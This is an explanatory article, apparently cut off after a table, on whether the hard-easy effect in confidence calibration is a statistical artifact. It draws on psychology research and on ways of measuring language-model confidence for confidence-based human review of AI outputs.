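# Is the hard-easy effect in AI confidence a statistical artifact, and does it matter for oversight?

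## The hard-easy effect and how confidence is measured

The hard-easy effect is the tendency for people's confidence to exceed the share of answers they get right on hard sets of questions and to fall below it on easy sets. In 1960, F. R. Clarke played words mixed with noise to five listeners, who were overconfident about the words that were hard to make out and underconfident about the clearer ones (reviewed in Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, *Calibration of Probabilities*, 1976). Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found the same pattern in large language models (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026).

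Psychologists have argued about what causes the hard-easy effect since the early 1990s. Some attribute it to measurement noise and regression to the mean (cases that are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on another that is only loosely related to it), some to how experimenters choose their questions, and some to judges who really do adjust too little when a task gets harder.

A manager might let an AI model process insurance claims and ask her staff to check the ones the model is less sure of. She needs to know how often the model is right when it reports 90% confidence. If the true rate is 70%, three in ten of the decisions she accepts at that level are wrong, even if random error can explain the gap. But the cause of the gap could still affect whether the 70% rate holds next month, when a batch of unusually difficult claims comes in.

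### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on people comes from tests in which a participant reads a question with two possible answers, picks one, and writes down the probability that the pick is correct. For example, the participant might have to decide whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. A blind guess is right half the time, so the scale runs from 50% to 100%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, told their participants that .5 meant complete uncertainty, .6 meant about 6 chances out of 10 of being right, and 1.0 meant complete certainty.

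Stated confidence is the number the participant writes down. Accuracy is the share of answers in a set that are correct. The overconfidence score is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, so a negative score means underconfidence. The twelve untrained participants in the 1980 study averaged 74.1% confidence and 68.4% accuracy, a score of +5.7 percentage points.

The results that made the effect well known came three years earlier, in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?* (1977). In one experiment, people looked at twelve children's drawings and judged whether each came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, but their mean confidence was 68%. Another group read market reports on twelve stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*,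 gives their accuracy as 47% and their confidence as 65%. As the material got easier, the gap shrank and then reversed, so that people were underconfident.

Accounts differ on where overconfidence changes to underconfidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, report the 1977 finding as overconfidence below an accuracy of about 75% and underconfidence above it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves put the crossover at about 80%, and data from their untrained group in 1980 suggested 78%. The difference matters somewhat because 75% is the midpoint of a scale from 50% to 100%, and several of the statistical explanations predict a crossover near the middle.

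Participants were generally more confident on easier questions, but their confidence varied too little. Across sixteen experiments and parts of experiments, Lichtenstein and colleagues report a correlation of .91 between mean confidence and accuracy. But accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%, less than half the spread in accuracy.

In much of this early work, experimenters classified questions as easy or hard by how many participants had answered them correctly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledged in 1980 that this inflates the difference between easy and hard sets. A question may be classified as hard partly because participants happened to miss it, and those same chance misses make them look overconfident about it.

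The two psychologists had already tried to avoid this problem. They used earlier results from a long, varied test to choose 50 hard questions and 50 easy ones, then gave the hard set to 48 new people and the easy set to 45. The results looked essentially the same as before. In 1980 they went further and based difficulty on the content of the questions. Every question asked which of two places had more inhabitants, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two events happened first. Each question therefore compared two numbers, and the closer they were, the harder the question was likely to be. They divided the larger number by the smaller and split the 500 questions at the median ratio, 1.84. Participants got 81.4% right in the easy half and 57.8% in the hard half. Even among the twelve untrained participants, ten were underconfident on the easy half.

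Halves like these are difficulty classes, which are groups of tasks that someone can identify as easier or harder before knowing the answers. Much of the dispute over the effect is about whether a given experiment used difficulty classes or sorted the tasks by their results.

### Calibration and discrimination

The overconfidence score is an average, so it leaves out a lot of information. The table below shows ten answers to multiple-choice questions, seven right and three wrong. Two judges gave these same answers but with different levels of confidence.

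| Answer | Result | Judge A's confidence | Judge B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 6 | right | 70% | 60% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 60% |
| 8 | wrong | 70% | 60% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 70% | 60% |

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. A calibrated judge is right on 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence. Judge A said 70% ten times and was right seven times, so A is perfectly calibrated and has an overconfidence score of zero. Judge B has a mean confidence of 75% and a score of +5 points. B was right on all five of the 90% answers but only two of the five 60% answers, so B was underconfident by 10 points at the higher level and overconfident by 20 at the lower. The overall score of +5 shows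 little about either error.

But B is more useful for finding mistakes, because all three errors are among the five answers B rated at 60%. A gave every answer the same confidence, so a checker can't use A's ratings to decide where to look. Unlike B, A lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its general level.

Researchers show calibration with a calibration curve. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence (60% to 69%, 70% to 79% and so on) and plot each group's accuracy against its mean confidence. Points on the diagonal mean perfect calibration, and points below it mean overconfidence. B's curve would have two points, one above the diagonal at 90% and one below it at 60%.

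Research on AI models usually boils the curve down to a single figure, the expected calibration error or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |aₘ − cₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in group m, aₘ the accuracy of that group and cₘ its mean confidence. The result is 0 for A and 15 points for B (half of 10 plus half of 20). Michael and colleagues use ten groups of equal width and an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%. Adams and Adams proposed a score of the same form in 1961, which the 1976 review describes as a "mean absolute discrepancy score". The formula drops the sign of each gap, so an ECE of 15 points can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. Researchers therefore report the overconfidence score beside it.

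Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, measure discrimination separately and call it resolution. They subtract the overall accuracy from the accuracy of each confidence group, square the difference, and average the squares, weighting each group by its size. Judge A has only one group, so the index is 0, meaning A's confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. For B it is 0.09, and the maximum at 70% accuracy is 0.21. A common alternative is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for A, which is chance, and about 0.86 for B.

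The distinction matters for recalibration, which replaces stated confidence with the past success rate at that level. Recalibration would turn B's 90% into 100% and B's 60% into 40%, making B calibrated as well as discriminating. It would change nothing for A. Ten answers serve only as an illustration here, since Plous notes that a reliable assessment takes hundreds of judgments.

Laboratory studies also show that calibration and discrimination can change separately. In Baranski and Petrusic's experiments on visual judgments, telling people after each trial whether they had been right improved discrimination on difficult tasks but did not affect calibration. As the judgments got harder, participants showed the usual shift from underconfidence to overconfidence, and their discrimination fell. On the hardest comparisons, confidence was therefore too high overall and less useful for identifying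 wrong answers.

### Getting a number from a model

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask the model to state one. Michael and colleagues had eleven models give a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question, rescaled the probabilities when they did not add up to 100%, and took the figure for the model's favored option as its confidence. Stated figures are coarse. On a test about life expectancy, the six models not marketed as reasoning models gave a multiple of 5% about 91% of the time, and people also tend to give such round figures.

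A researcher can also measure confidence using the probabilities a language model computes as it answers. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the answer is a letter, the researcher takes the probabilities of the possible letters and rescales them to add up to 100%. Some developers do not make these probabilities available, and the team could not get usable ones for DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3.

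The probability a model gives its answer letter can also mislead, because many models reason in writing before they answer. If the reasoning ends by naming C as the answer, the letter C is almost certain to follow. Its probability then measures how predictable the letter is after that reasoning, not how likely the reasoning is to be right.

The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in token choice, and count how often each answer appears. If 14 of 20 runs give the same answer, the estimate is 70%. This needs no self-assessment from the model and no access to token probabilities, but it takes twenty runs where the other methods take one, and with open-ended answers someone has to decide which wordings mean the same thing. It also gives a wrong answer 100% confidence if the model repeats it in every run.

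These figures can differ for a single answer. A model might state 85% confidence, assign a probability of 99% to the letter it writes, and repeat that answer in only 12 of 20 runs. In GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. The two had similar ECE, though stated confidence was often slightly better. Anyone who calls a model overconfident should therefore say how they measured its confidence.

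### Responsiveness

The hard-easy effect concerns change: what happens to confidence when accuracy falls. Responsiveness is the number of points by which confidence changes when accuracy changes by one point. For an easy set and a hard set of tasks, with C for mean stated confidence and A for accuracy,

responsiveness r = (C on easy − C on hard) / (A on easy − A on hard)

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff introduced this ratio in 1980 as a measure of sensitivity to difficulty. A value of 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. The mean was .37 for the untrained group and .60 for eight people who did research on probability judgment, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, and nobody in the study reached 1.

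The size of the hard-easy effect follows by simple algebra. Suppose accuracy falls by d points from the easy set to the hard one. Confidence falls by r × d. The overconfidence score is C − A, so it loses r × d points on account of confidence and gains d points on account of accuracy, a net rise of (1 − r) × d. Divide by d, the increase in difficulty:

slope of overconfidence on difficulty = 1 − r

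The same identity holds for a regression line through many sets of tasks, provided difficulty is defined as one minus accuracy. If difficulty is measured another way, such as by the ratio of two populations, the formula holds only to the extent that accuracy changes point for point with that measure. At a responsiveness of .37, the slope is .63. The hard half of the 1980 test was 23.6 points harder than the easy half, so confidence would drop by about 9 points from the easy half to the hard half, and overconfidence would rise by about 15.

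The slope does not depend on the general level of confidence. If a judge lowers their confidence in every answer by ten points, their overconfidence score falls by ten points on every set and the crossover moves, but their responsiveness stays the same. The slope also does not show what causes a hard-easy effect. Any responsiveness below 1 produces one, whether the shortfall comes from random error in the reports, an odd choice of questions or a judge who fails to notice that the task has become harder.

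In practice, a model's confidence often determines which answers a person reviews. With a threshold of 90%, for example, software accepts every answer at or above that level and escalates the rest to a person for review. If a model's confidence stays above 90% on hard tasks, the software will escalate none of its answers on those tasks, however many are wrong.

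## The case that the effect is a statistical artifact

A judge who knows exactly how likely they are to be right can still show a hard-easy effect. Suppose a judge takes many 20-question tests, states 75% confidence on every question, and has a 75% chance of getting each one right. The judge averages 15 right answers per test, but many scores are higher or lower by chance. The standard deviation of accuracy from test to test is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about 9.7 percentage points. The table shows some possible results.

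| Right answers out of 20 | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence score | Share of tests with this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 55% | 75% | +20 | 2.7% |
| 13 | 65% | 75% | +10 | 11.2% |
| 15 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 20.2% |
| 17 | 85% | 75% | −10 | 13.4% |
| 19 | 95% | 75% | −20 | 2.1% |

All the tests were equally hard, but a researcher who called the low-scoring ones hard and the high-scoring ones easy would find overconfidence on the "hard" tests, underconfidence on the "easy" tests and a responsiveness of 0. If the judge took new tests in place of the low-scoring ones, average accuracy would return to 75% and the overconfidence would disappear.

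Any chance error in measuring accuracy also enters the overconfidence score, with the opposite sign. Juslin and colleagues call this linear dependency. They distinguish it from scale-end effects, regression caused by measurement error, and regression between true values. Any of these can produce a hard-easy effect on its own, usually with a crossover near 75%. They found only a few studies that controlled for even one of these problems.

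### How much luck can explain

Linear dependency matters more when chance swings in scores are large compared with the real differences in difficulty. Suppose true accuracy varies across tests with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the judge's mean confidence matches true accuracy exactly on every test. With 20 questions per test, the measured responsiveness would be only about .53, because nearly half the variation in scores would come from luck. With 200 questions per test, it would be about .92. Luck can therefore account for much of the effect on short tests but little of it on long ones.

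Linear dependency also cannot explain Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 result, because they sorted questions by the ratio of the two numbers being compared. With that sorting, luck is as likely to raise accuracy on the hard half as on the easy half, so it does not bias the comparison.

The 9.7-point figure assumes that luck on one question is unrelated to luck on the next, and in practice the swings can be larger. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, describes an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. Before the draw, it is rational to be 60% confident of heads on each toss. But the tosses will come up all heads or all tails, so accuracy will be 100% or 0%, and the rational forecast will look badly wrong in both cases.

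Questions on a general knowledge test can be related in a similar way. Someone might answer a dozen questions about populations by picking the country they have heard more about. Juslin and colleagues point out that this kind of inference applies to many possible questions, and that a researcher may happen to choose an unusually large share on which it fails. Testing more people would not remove this error if they all answered the same questions.

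Dorst also gives the extreme case of sorting by results, in which a rational person's answers are split into right and wrong. Accuracy on the wrong answers is zero, so any confidence in them counts as overconfidence, and anything short of certainty in the right answers counts as underconfidence. Calling a test hard because people scored badly on it is a milder version of this sorting.

### Errors at the ends of the scale

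Scale-end effects come from randomness in how people report their confidence, and can occur even without luck in accuracy. On a scale from 50% to 100%, a person who is certain can only err downward and a person who is guessing can only err upward, so random errors lower the average report on very easy questions and raise it on very hard ones.

Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with what they call the combined error model. In the version they used, a person has a correct belief about the chance of being right but reports it with a normally distributed random error. Results above 100% become 100%, and results below 50% become 50%. They fitted the model to almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory and got an error variance of .02, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

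Suppose a person is certain of every answer and always right, but reports that confidence with some random error. Reports can't go above 100%, so only the half of the errors that lower them have any effect. If the errors have a standard deviation of 14 points, the average report is about 94%, and the person looks underconfident by 6 points. By the same arithmetic, someone who guesses on every question and is right half the time reports an average of about 56% and looks overconfident by 6 points.

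Between these two extremes, the model gives a slope of −.22, so the overconfidence score falls by .22 points for each one-point rise in accuracy. The Swedish team plots overconfidence against accuracy rather than difficulty, so a hard-easy effect appears as a negative slope. A slope of −.22 corresponds to a responsiveness of .78.

The model fitted the data closely (r² = .99) with only one adjustable parameter for error, but a good fit does not show that the errors are random. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, notes that such a model can also fit data from people with a systematic bias, such as a habit of ignoring the answer they did not choose. He adds that the error variances Juslin's group estimated probably include some systematic bias as well as noise. If so, part of what the group attributes to the ends of the scale is a real flaw in judgment.

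### Two kinds of regression

The other two mechanisms are forms of regression to the mean, and both depend on a loose relation between confidence and accuracy. If a researcher picks the topics on which people scored worst, people's confidence on those topics will usually be below average too, but by less than their accuracy. They will therefore look overconfident on those topics, and for the same reason they will look underconfident on the topics where they scored best.

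Measurement error is one reason mean confidence and accuracy are only loosely related. Confidence reports contain errors and accuracy contains luck, so the two would not be perfectly correlated on a short test even if they were in the long run. This part of the regression toward the mean would shrink toward zero if people could answer unlimited questions on each topic.

Average confidence may also differ from accuracy even over all possible questions on a topic. People might be right about the areas of countries 62% of the time but have an average confidence of 70%, while on another topic the figures might be 85% and 80%. Juslin and colleagues call this population regression and say it "seems like a more genuine effect" than the other three, because the same topics would show the same gaps if someone repeated the study.

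They still doubt that a bias in how people process information explains the effect. One popular theory held that people search their memory for evidence in favor of the answer they have picked, which would make them overconfident. But this theory could explain underconfidence on easy topics only if people switched to favoring evidence against their answer once accuracy rose above 75%. The team accepts, however, that population regression could have a psychological cause, such as noise in memory.

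Juslin, Olsson and Björkman (1997), in *Brunswikian and Thurstonian Origins of Bias in Probability Assessment*, worked out one such cause. In one of their models, people learn from a limited number of cases how often a clue leads to the right answer. Suppose a clue works 60% of the time, but it worked in eight of the ten cases a person has seen. The person may then state 80% confidence whenever they use the clue, which accurately reflects their experience but is 20 points too high. The researchers showed that this model predicts a moderate hard-easy effect, as does a model with random errors in reporting. They found a moderate effect across 25 tasks from their laboratory.

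The word "artifact" therefore fits linear dependency better than population regression. Overconfidence from linear dependency vanishes when people answer new questions, but overconfidence from population regression returns on the next set of questions about the same topic.

### True judgment plus random error

In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalyzed three studies and got both overconfidence and underconfidence from the same data by changing the method of analysis. They were trying to reconcile two lines of research. Psychologists who studied how people revise their opinions had found that estimates were not extreme enough for the evidence, while those who studied calibration had found overconfidence. The first group calculated the average estimate for each objective probability. The calibration researchers calculated how often people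 were right at each level of stated confidence.

They then produced both effects at once with a model in which random error changes people's true judgments before they report them. The model applies the error to the logarithm of the odds, so the reported probability always stays between 0% and 100%.

For example, a forecaster might privately judge the chance of rain exactly right on each of 300 days, of which 100 have a 90% chance, 100 have a 50% chance and 100 have a 10% chance. Before she reports each judgment, a random error either triples the odds of rain or cuts them to a third, with equal probability. A 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 27 to 1 (96%) or 3 to 1 (75%). A 50% chance becomes 75% or 25%, and a 10% chance becomes 25% or 4%.

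| How the days are grouped | Group | Average report | Share of days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her report | 96% | 96% | 90% |
| By her report | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| By her report | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| By her report | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| By the true chance | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| By the true chance | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| By the true chance | 10% | 14% | 10% |

The forecasts are too extreme when grouped by her reports. When she reports 75%, it rains on only 70% of days, because half of those reports come from days with a 50% chance of rain that she happened to overestimate. But the same forecasts are too cautious when grouped by the true chance of rain. Her reports average only 86% on days with a 90% chance, because errors can lower a high probability much further than they can raise it.

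Both halves of the table are correct, but they have different uses. Someone deciding whether to cancel a picnic needs the first grouping, because they know the report and want to know how often it rains after such a report. A researcher studying how reports vary with the true chance of rain needs the second.

The example also produces a hard-easy effect. Suppose the forecaster has to predict either rain or dry weather and state her confidence. On the 100 uncertain days she states 75% and is right half the time, a score of +25. On the other 200 days she states an average of 86% and is right 90% of the time, a score of −4. This pattern doesn't depend on sorting the days by results. Although noise caused the gap, it would recur on the next 100 uncertain days. If weather charts could identify such days in advance, those days would form a difficulty class, and anyone who relied on her stated confidence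 on them would be wrong far more often than they expected.

### Merkle's condition

Merkle's contribution was to work out exactly when a hard-easy effect appears. For each test in a series, let d be the proportion of correct answers and f the mean confidence. The overconfidence score is f − d. A hard-easy effect means that the score tends to fall as d rises, or in other words that the covariance between d and f − d is negative. That covariance can be broken up as follows:

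cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

= sd(d) × corr(d, f) × sd(f) − sd(d)²

= sd(d) × [sd(f) × corr(d, f) − sd(d)]

Here sd is the standard deviation across tests and corr is the correlation. As long as the tests differ in accuracy, sd(d) is positive, so the sign depends on the expression in brackets. A hard-easy effect appears if and only if

sd(f) × corr(d, f) < sd(d)

Dividing both sides by sd(d) turns the left side into the slope of a regression line of confidence on accuracy, which is the responsiveness. The condition is therefore that responsiveness is below 1. Because a correlation cannot be greater than 1, the condition always holds if confidence varies less across tests than accuracy does.

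Merkle argues that practically every judge meets this condition. Careless judges meet it because their confidence is unrelated to the questions, so their correlation is 0, which is less than sd(d). His example of a careless judge is a student who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes.

For other judges, he uses a version of the error model. The judge has a true probability t of being right on each question and reports t plus a random error with variance σ². Apart from a factor for the number of questions, which is the same in both formulas and cancels out, the variances are

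accuracy: var(t) + E[t(1 − t)]

confidence: var(t) + σ²

E stands for the average over questions. The term t(1 − t) is the luck involved in a single question, since a person with a 75% chance of being right will sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. Confidence varies less than accuracy whenever

σ² < E[t(1 − t)]

A perfect judge reports its true chances without error, so its σ² is 0. The right-hand side is above 0 unless the judge is certain about every question, so a perfect judge meets the condition on any realistic test.

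Ordinary judges fall in between. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, the average of t(1 − t) is .167. Merkle compares this with the error variances of .015 to .03 that Juslin and colleagues had estimated from experiments. The standard deviation of the errors would have to reach about 41 points, on a scale only 50 points wide, before the effect could disappear, while the estimates are between 12 and 17 points. The .167 figure is also cautious, because it assumes a perfect correlation between confidence and accuracy. Noisy reports lower that correlation, so a hard-easy effect can still appear with larger errors.

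Other spreads of difficulty gave similar bounds. The bound was .145 for a test on which people were either guessing or certain on most questions, and .089 for one made up mostly of statements that people knew to be false. It fell to .03 only when Merkle assumed that people were almost certain about every question. He also simulated judges whose reports had to stay within the scale, with 1,000 tests of 50 questions in each simulated data set. Of the 353,495 data sets, 146 showed no hard-easy effect, all from the most extreme difficulty settings.

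A few experiments have found more overconfidence on an easy test than on a hard one. Merkle discusses four such reversals from two studies. He argues that two tests are too few to measure a trend, and that a reversed pair can easily occur in a series of tests that shows a clear hard-easy effect overall.

He concludes that the effect reveals nothing about how good a judge is. His proof supports this for the presence of the effect, but not in general for its size. The calculation assumes that every test draws its questions from the same pool, so the tests differ in difficulty only by chance. Under that assumption, with true probabilities spread evenly from 50% to 100%, a perfect judge has a slope of −.89 and a careless one −1, which would be hard to tell apart in an experiment. But if a researcher builds long tests that really do differ in difficulty, a perfect judge's slope moves close to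 0 while a careless judge's stays at −1, so the researcher can then learn a good deal about the judge from the size of the effect.

### Correcting the data

Juslin and colleagues tried to find out how much of the effect remains after correction. They used 17 data sets from their own laboratory, all with questions drawn at random from a defined subject, such as the countries of the world.

To account for scale-end effects, they relied on the error model's predicted slope of −.22. To account for linear dependency, they used a method from Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*. They split the questions in each data set into two groups, measured difficulty on one group and overconfidence on the other, and then swapped the groups. This kept the same chance error, such as a lucky run on one group of questions, from entering both measures.

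| Correction | Slope | 95% confidence interval | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −.63 | −.94 to −.32 | .37 |
| Scale-end effects | −.41 | −.72 to −.10 | .59 |
| Linear dependency | −.42 | −.69 to −.15 | .58 |
| Both | −.20 | −.47 to +.07 | .80 |

A hard-easy effect remains with either correction alone, and the interval excludes 0. With both corrections, the slope is no longer statistically significant. The predicted overconfidence score on the corrected line is +3 points for a set with 50% accuracy and −6 points for one with 100%. The researchers call this "near elimination" of the effect.

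The last interval is too wide to show that the effect is gone. It includes 0, but also −.47, three quarters of the uncorrected slope of −.63. If the true slope were −.47, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 60% would raise overconfidence by 14 points. If the corrections are sound, the interval does make it unlikely that the true slope is as steep as −.63.

The real uncertainty may be even larger. Swapping the groups of questions turned 17 data sets into 34 points, but both points in a pair come from the same people and the same topic. If the second point in each pair added no new information, the interval would be about 1.4 times as wide, from roughly −.58 to +.18. Juslin and colleagues themselves advise caution because they applied one correction on top of the other, and mistakes in the assumptions behind each could add up.

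Both corrections might also remove too much of the effect. The scale-end correction takes .22 off the slope on the assumption that the errors in people's reports are random, which Merkle gives reason to doubt. The split may remove too much because half a test measures difficulty less precisely than a whole test, and noise in that measure flattens the slope.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let b be the slope between true values, V the real variance in accuracy between data sets, and E the variance due to luck on a full set of questions. If luck in accuracy is the only source of error, the expected slopes are

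full sets: (bV − E) / (V + E) = −.63

split sets: bV / (V + 2E) = −.42

Solving the two equations gives E at about 17% of V and a true slope of about −.57. On these figures, removing the artifact accounts for only a small part of the change from −.63 to −.42, and the flattening accounts for the rest. The two measured slopes are too uncertain to make −.57 reliable, but the calculation shows that the true slope may be steeper than −.42.

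Klayman and colleagues used the same method in their own experiments, and their results were more favorable to the artifact view. Overconfidence varied by subject area "but not as a function of difficulty". They found little general overconfidence on questions with two possible answers, but pronounced overconfidence when people gave a range that they thought would contain an unknown number. Some systematic gaps between confidence and accuracy therefore remained even with a method designed to remove statistical effects.

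Juslin and colleagues found further support in a larger collection of 130 data sets, which they sorted by mean confidence instead of accuracy. Mean confidence contains much less chance error than accuracy, so linear dependency should have less influence. The slope then did not differ reliably from 0. In the 35 data sets with randomly drawn questions, overconfidence stayed near 0 whether people were more confident or less. But mean confidence had a standard deviation of only 4 points across these 35 data sets, so they are a weak test of what happens when confidence is very high or very low.

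### Replies to the artifact view

Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, accept that plotting accuracy against confidence gives a different line from plotting confidence against accuracy, but they deny that this makes overconfidence an illusion. Mean confidence minus accuracy is a single number for a set of answers, and it does not depend on which variable goes on which axis. They argue that if a data set looks overconfident in one plot and underconfident in another, the researcher has used the wrong index, such as the slope of a regression line.

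Brenner and colleagues also respond to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who had objected that average confidence and the percentage of right answers are not comparable. Experimenters tell participants to use the scale so that 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right, so a mismatch means at the very least that people are not using the scale as instructed. Brenner and colleagues argue that this matters because people also use probabilities to communicate. A client whose lawyer is 99% confident of winning would have good reason to be upset on learning that the lawyer wins only 75% of such cases. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, objects to the artifact view because he thinks researchers who call overconfidence a regression effect use "overconfidence" to mean something different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain.

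These replies give good reasons to use the overconfidence score as a measure, but they do not show that the hard-easy effect is evidence of a flaw in judgment. Brenner and colleagues expect a negative correlation between overconfidence and accuracy "on purely statistical grounds", which is the artifact view's main claim about the effect.

Noise can also change the overconfidence score, which does not depend on any plot. The forecaster who had to predict rain or dry weather stated an average confidence of 82% over the 300 days and was right 77% of the time, which gives a score of about +5. Her private judgments were perfect, so random error produced the whole gap. Juslin, Olsson and Björkman found that people were more overconfident when they gave the probability of a statement on a scale from 0% to 100% than when they picked an answer and used a scale from 50% to 100%, as the researchers'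 error model predicts.

To show that people are biased, a researcher therefore has to find more overconfidence than noise would produce. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), in *On the Importance of Random Error in the Study of Probability Judgment*, developed a method for this. They predict how overconfident a person would appear if their true judgments were perfectly calibrated but their reports contained random error, then compare that prediction with the actual data. In a new study, they found clear overconfidence beyond the predicted level.

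The result is more convincing because Budescu and Wallsten had helped create the 1994 noise model. They had shown that random error can look like overconfidence, then found that it did not account for all the overconfidence in their own data. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (Brenner, 2000) also criticizes the earlier paper by Erev and colleagues.

However, the finding by Budescu and colleagues concerns the general level of confidence. A person who is 10 points too confident on every set of questions, hard or easy, would show bias beyond noise on their test and still have a responsiveness of 1. Such bias is therefore compatible with the result from Klayman and colleagues, who found an overall tendency toward overconfidence that did not grow with difficulty.

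## The case that the effect comes from how questions are chosen

Most people are surprised to learn that Rome is farther north than New York. In most pairs of northern cities, the one with milder winters is farther south, so anyone who judges by climate will pick New York as the more northern city and feel fairly sure about it. Brenner and colleagues, who use this example, don't think asking which city is farther north is deceptive, but they point out that a test with many questions like it is bound to make people look overconfident.

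Some psychologists think the way questions are chosen explains most of the overconfidence in laboratory studies and much of the hard-easy effect. They argue that people's confidence matches their accuracy on the questions they meet in ordinary life, but test writers tend to choose questions where ordinary knowledge leads to the wrong answer.

### How a good clue can mislead

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) proposes a theory of how people decide how confident they are in an answer. People asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants first search their memory. If they recall that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 people and Bonn more than 290,000, they answer "Bonn" with 100% confidence. Memory is sometimes wrong, so a few of the answers given with 100% confidence will be wrong.

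People usually don't know the population figures, so they rely on clues, which the theory calls cues. A German might ask whether either city has a team in the Bundesliga, the country's top soccer league, because large cities are more likely to have one. The researchers checked this cue for West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. In pairs where only one city had a team in the 1988/89 season, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. Other cues include whether a city is a state capital and whether the person has heard of it.

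According to the theory, people try the clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stop at the first one that separates the two cities. They choose the city it favors, and their confidence is the clue's success rate, as learned from experience. Someone who uses the soccer clue would state about 91% confidence. If no clue separates the cities, they guess and state 50%.

People who have learned the success rates correctly will be well calibrated on random pairs of German cities. Gigerenzer and colleagues assume that people do learn them correctly. They call this a "bold assumption" but support it with research suggesting that people need very little effort to keep track of how often things happen.

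The theory treats two sources of difficulty differently. A test can be hard because even the best clue on its subject is weak. A person whose best clue works 60% of the time will state 60% confidence and be right 60% of the time, so they are not overconfident. But a test can also be hard because its writer picked questions on which a good clue fails. Suppose a clue works for 80% of the pairs of cities in a country, and a person who knows this takes three tests.

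| How the writer chose the questions | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favored surprising pairs | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| Drew pairs at random | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Avoided surprising pairs | 95% | 80% | −15 |

The person's responsiveness across these tests is 0, even though they are perfectly calibrated on random pairs. They can't lower their confidence on the surprising questions because they can't tell which ones are surprising without knowing the answers.

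This reasoning may also explain part of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 result, in which the hard questions compared numbers that were close together. Clues probably fail more often for two cities of similar size, but participants could not work out the ratio of the populations without knowing both. Some of their failure to adjust may therefore have come from missing information rather than poor judgment.

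The theory also predicts that people will seem less confident if a researcher asks how many questions they got right overall. They can base that estimate on their results in similar tests, which probably included some surprising questions. In R. S. May's study of students' knowledge of psychology, confidence in single answers averaged 81% and accuracy was 72%, but the students estimated that they had got only 63% right. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, accept this finding but think it occurs because people who judge a single case concentrate on its details and neglect what they know about their general success rate. The finding fits both accounts, so it can't show that the choice of questions causes the effect.

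Brenner and colleagues tested a related claim, that overconfidence disappears when people think in frequencies. They gave 39 Stanford students short personality profiles and asked how people with those profiles had answered questions such as whether they enjoy gambling. Half the students predicted one person's answers and stated their confidence. The other half estimated what percentage of people with that profile had given the answer. Both groups gave nearly the same figures, averaging 72.1%, while accuracy was 59.6%. Thinking in frequencies did not reduce overconfidence in this study, although the students were estimating how often other people gave an answer, not how often their own predictions were right.

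### Selected and random questions compared

In one comparison by Gigerenzer and colleagues, people got 72% of questions about city populations right and were not overconfident. On general knowledge questions, they got 53% right and were overconfident. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the general knowledge questions were harder, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole difference in overconfidence.

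Juslin and colleagues tried to settle the matter with their collection of 130 data sets from general knowledge tests with two possible answers. They called a set of questions representative only if the original study had drawn it at random from a defined domain, and they classified every other set as selected. To answer Griffin and Tversky, they also compared sets of equal difficulty, matching the 12 representative sets with accuracy below 70% to the 29 selected sets that had the same accuracy as one of them.

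| Question sets | Number of sets | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selected | 95 | 73% | 64% | +9 |
| All representative | 35 | 73% | 72% | +1 |
| Selected, matched for difficulty | 29 | 75% | 65% | +10 |
| Representative, matched for difficulty | 12 | 70% | 65% | +5 |

(The confidence figures for the matched sets are the sum of accuracy and the overconfidence score.)

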